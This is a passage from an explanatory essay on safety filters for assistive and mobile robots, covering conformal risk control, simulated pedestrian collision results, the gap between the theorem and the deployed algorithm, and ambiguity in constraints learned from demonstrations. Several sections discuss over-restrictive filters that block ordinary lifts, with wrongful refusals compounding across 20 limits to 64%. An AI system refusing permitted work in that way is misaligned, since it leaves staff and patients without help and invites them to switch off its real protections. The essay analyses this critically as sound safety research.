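Conformal risk control uses the smallest λ that keeps the average loss on recorded interactions below a target α, after correcting for limited data. Ordinary conformal prediction, which sets the alarm threshold in many failure detectors, controls how often an error exceeds a threshold, while risk control also accounts for how large the excess is. Because each moment in an interaction depends on the one before, the method gives more weight to recent data. A neural network then learns to predict a suitable λ for each situation, so the robot keeps further away when people are harder to predict.

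They tested the filter in simulation, with one person approaching head-on and with crowds whose movements came from a model trained on real pedestrians:

| Filter | Collisions, crowd | Goal reached, crowd | Collisions, one person | Goal reached, one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 38.8% | 96.4% | 16% | 100% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% | 0% | 14% |
| Adaptive margin | 3.0% | 84.8% | 2% | 78% |

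The adaptive margin gave the best balance, but the robot still broke its safety condition at a rate of 53% in crowds and 15% with one person. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that it missed their 99% target.

Their theorem covers a single 0.1-second time step. A run lasts 80 steps, so 99% safety at each step guarantees only a 20% chance of a run without any violation (about 45% if the steps are independent). The theorem also requires a second margin, ε, on top of λ. With their α of 0.01, a 99% guarantee needs an ε of at least 1. For a robot and a person who are both standing still, this second margin alone would increase the minimum distance from 1 metre to about 1.4. Their algorithm for running the robot leaves ε out and takes λ from the neural network, whose errors the theorem doesn't cover. The pedestrian data contained no robots, so the model can't reflect how people react to one.

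### Do constraints escape reward ambiguity?

A written constraint holds whatever the robot's objective is. A limit of 140 newtons on the force the robot applies to a patient's hand doesn't depend on the nurse's reward weights, discount factor or β, and it stays the same on another ward. But a constraint that the robot learns from demonstrations has much the same ambiguity as a learned reward.

In the two-route example, the inference worked because the robot knew what the penalty for a red cell would be if red was allowed. Suppose it doesn't know, and has to decide whether red is forbidden or merely has a penalty r of 8. A demonstrator who is free to use either route takes the white one 99.3% of the time when r is 8, and 100% of the time when red is forbidden. Starting from even odds, ten demonstrations of the white route raise the probability that red is forbidden to only 52%. Yet whether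 red is forbidden determines which route the robot should take from the other starting position.

A constraint is the case where r has no upper limit. The white walks aren't enough to establish that a constraint exists, because some finite penalty always fits them almost as well.

Regions that nobody had a reason to enter are even harder to interpret. Suppose the nurse never moves the robot's arm over the patient's face. The movement may be forbidden, or no lift may have required it. Scobee and Sastry's approach tends to allow such a region, because forbidding a route that people would hardly ever take does little to explain their behaviour. SafeQIL and the camera filter treat it as suspect because it is unfamiliar. The same demonstrations can therefore lead to different limits, depending on the default that the designers chose.

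Some behaviour can be shown to be safe without knowing the reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros mention CoCoRL, an earlier method that uses demonstrations with unknown rewards to learn a convex set of safe behaviours, in which any mixture of two safe behaviours is also safe. This holds if the limits apply to weighted sums of the average feature totals. For example, if a slow lift and a quick lift are both within the limits, so is a policy that alternates between them. The guarantee covers only mixtures of what people demonstrated, and does not establish whether behaviour outside the set is dangerous.

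### When forbidding too much is dangerous

The usual reply is that forbidding something harmless is a less serious mistake than allowing something harmful. From the other starting position, wrongly forbidding the red cell adds at most 7 to the robot's cost, because r is at least 3 and the detour has a cost of 10, while wrongly allowing it could add any amount.

This is a good argument about the worst case, but crossing red can still be the better choice on average, as it was under the earlier five-value posterior. Forbidding the cell is still sensible if red might be an open stairwell, but less so if it might be a carpet that someone would rather keep clean.

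Wrongful refusals also add up across limits. If a robot has 20 learned limits and each independently blocks 5% of lifts by mistake, the robot will refuse 64% of lifts. In the pedestrian tests, the fixed margin kept the robot from reaching its goal in most runs. Hospital staff would probably switch off a filter that blocked so much, and lose its protection against real hazards.

The argument fails when the forbidden action is the one that would prevent harm. If a patient slips during a lift, preventing a fall may require a faster and firmer grip than any nurse demonstrated. A filter built from the demonstrations would classify that grip as unfamiliar and slow the arm down, and a strict force limit might block it.

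Limits can also conflict. If a visitor leans over the bed while the robot is holding a patient, the arm may have to bend the patient's spine too far to keep its distance from the visitor. No action then satisfies every limit the filter enforces, so the engineers have to decide in advance which limit the robot should violate, with advice from people who know how each violation would affect the patient and the visitor.
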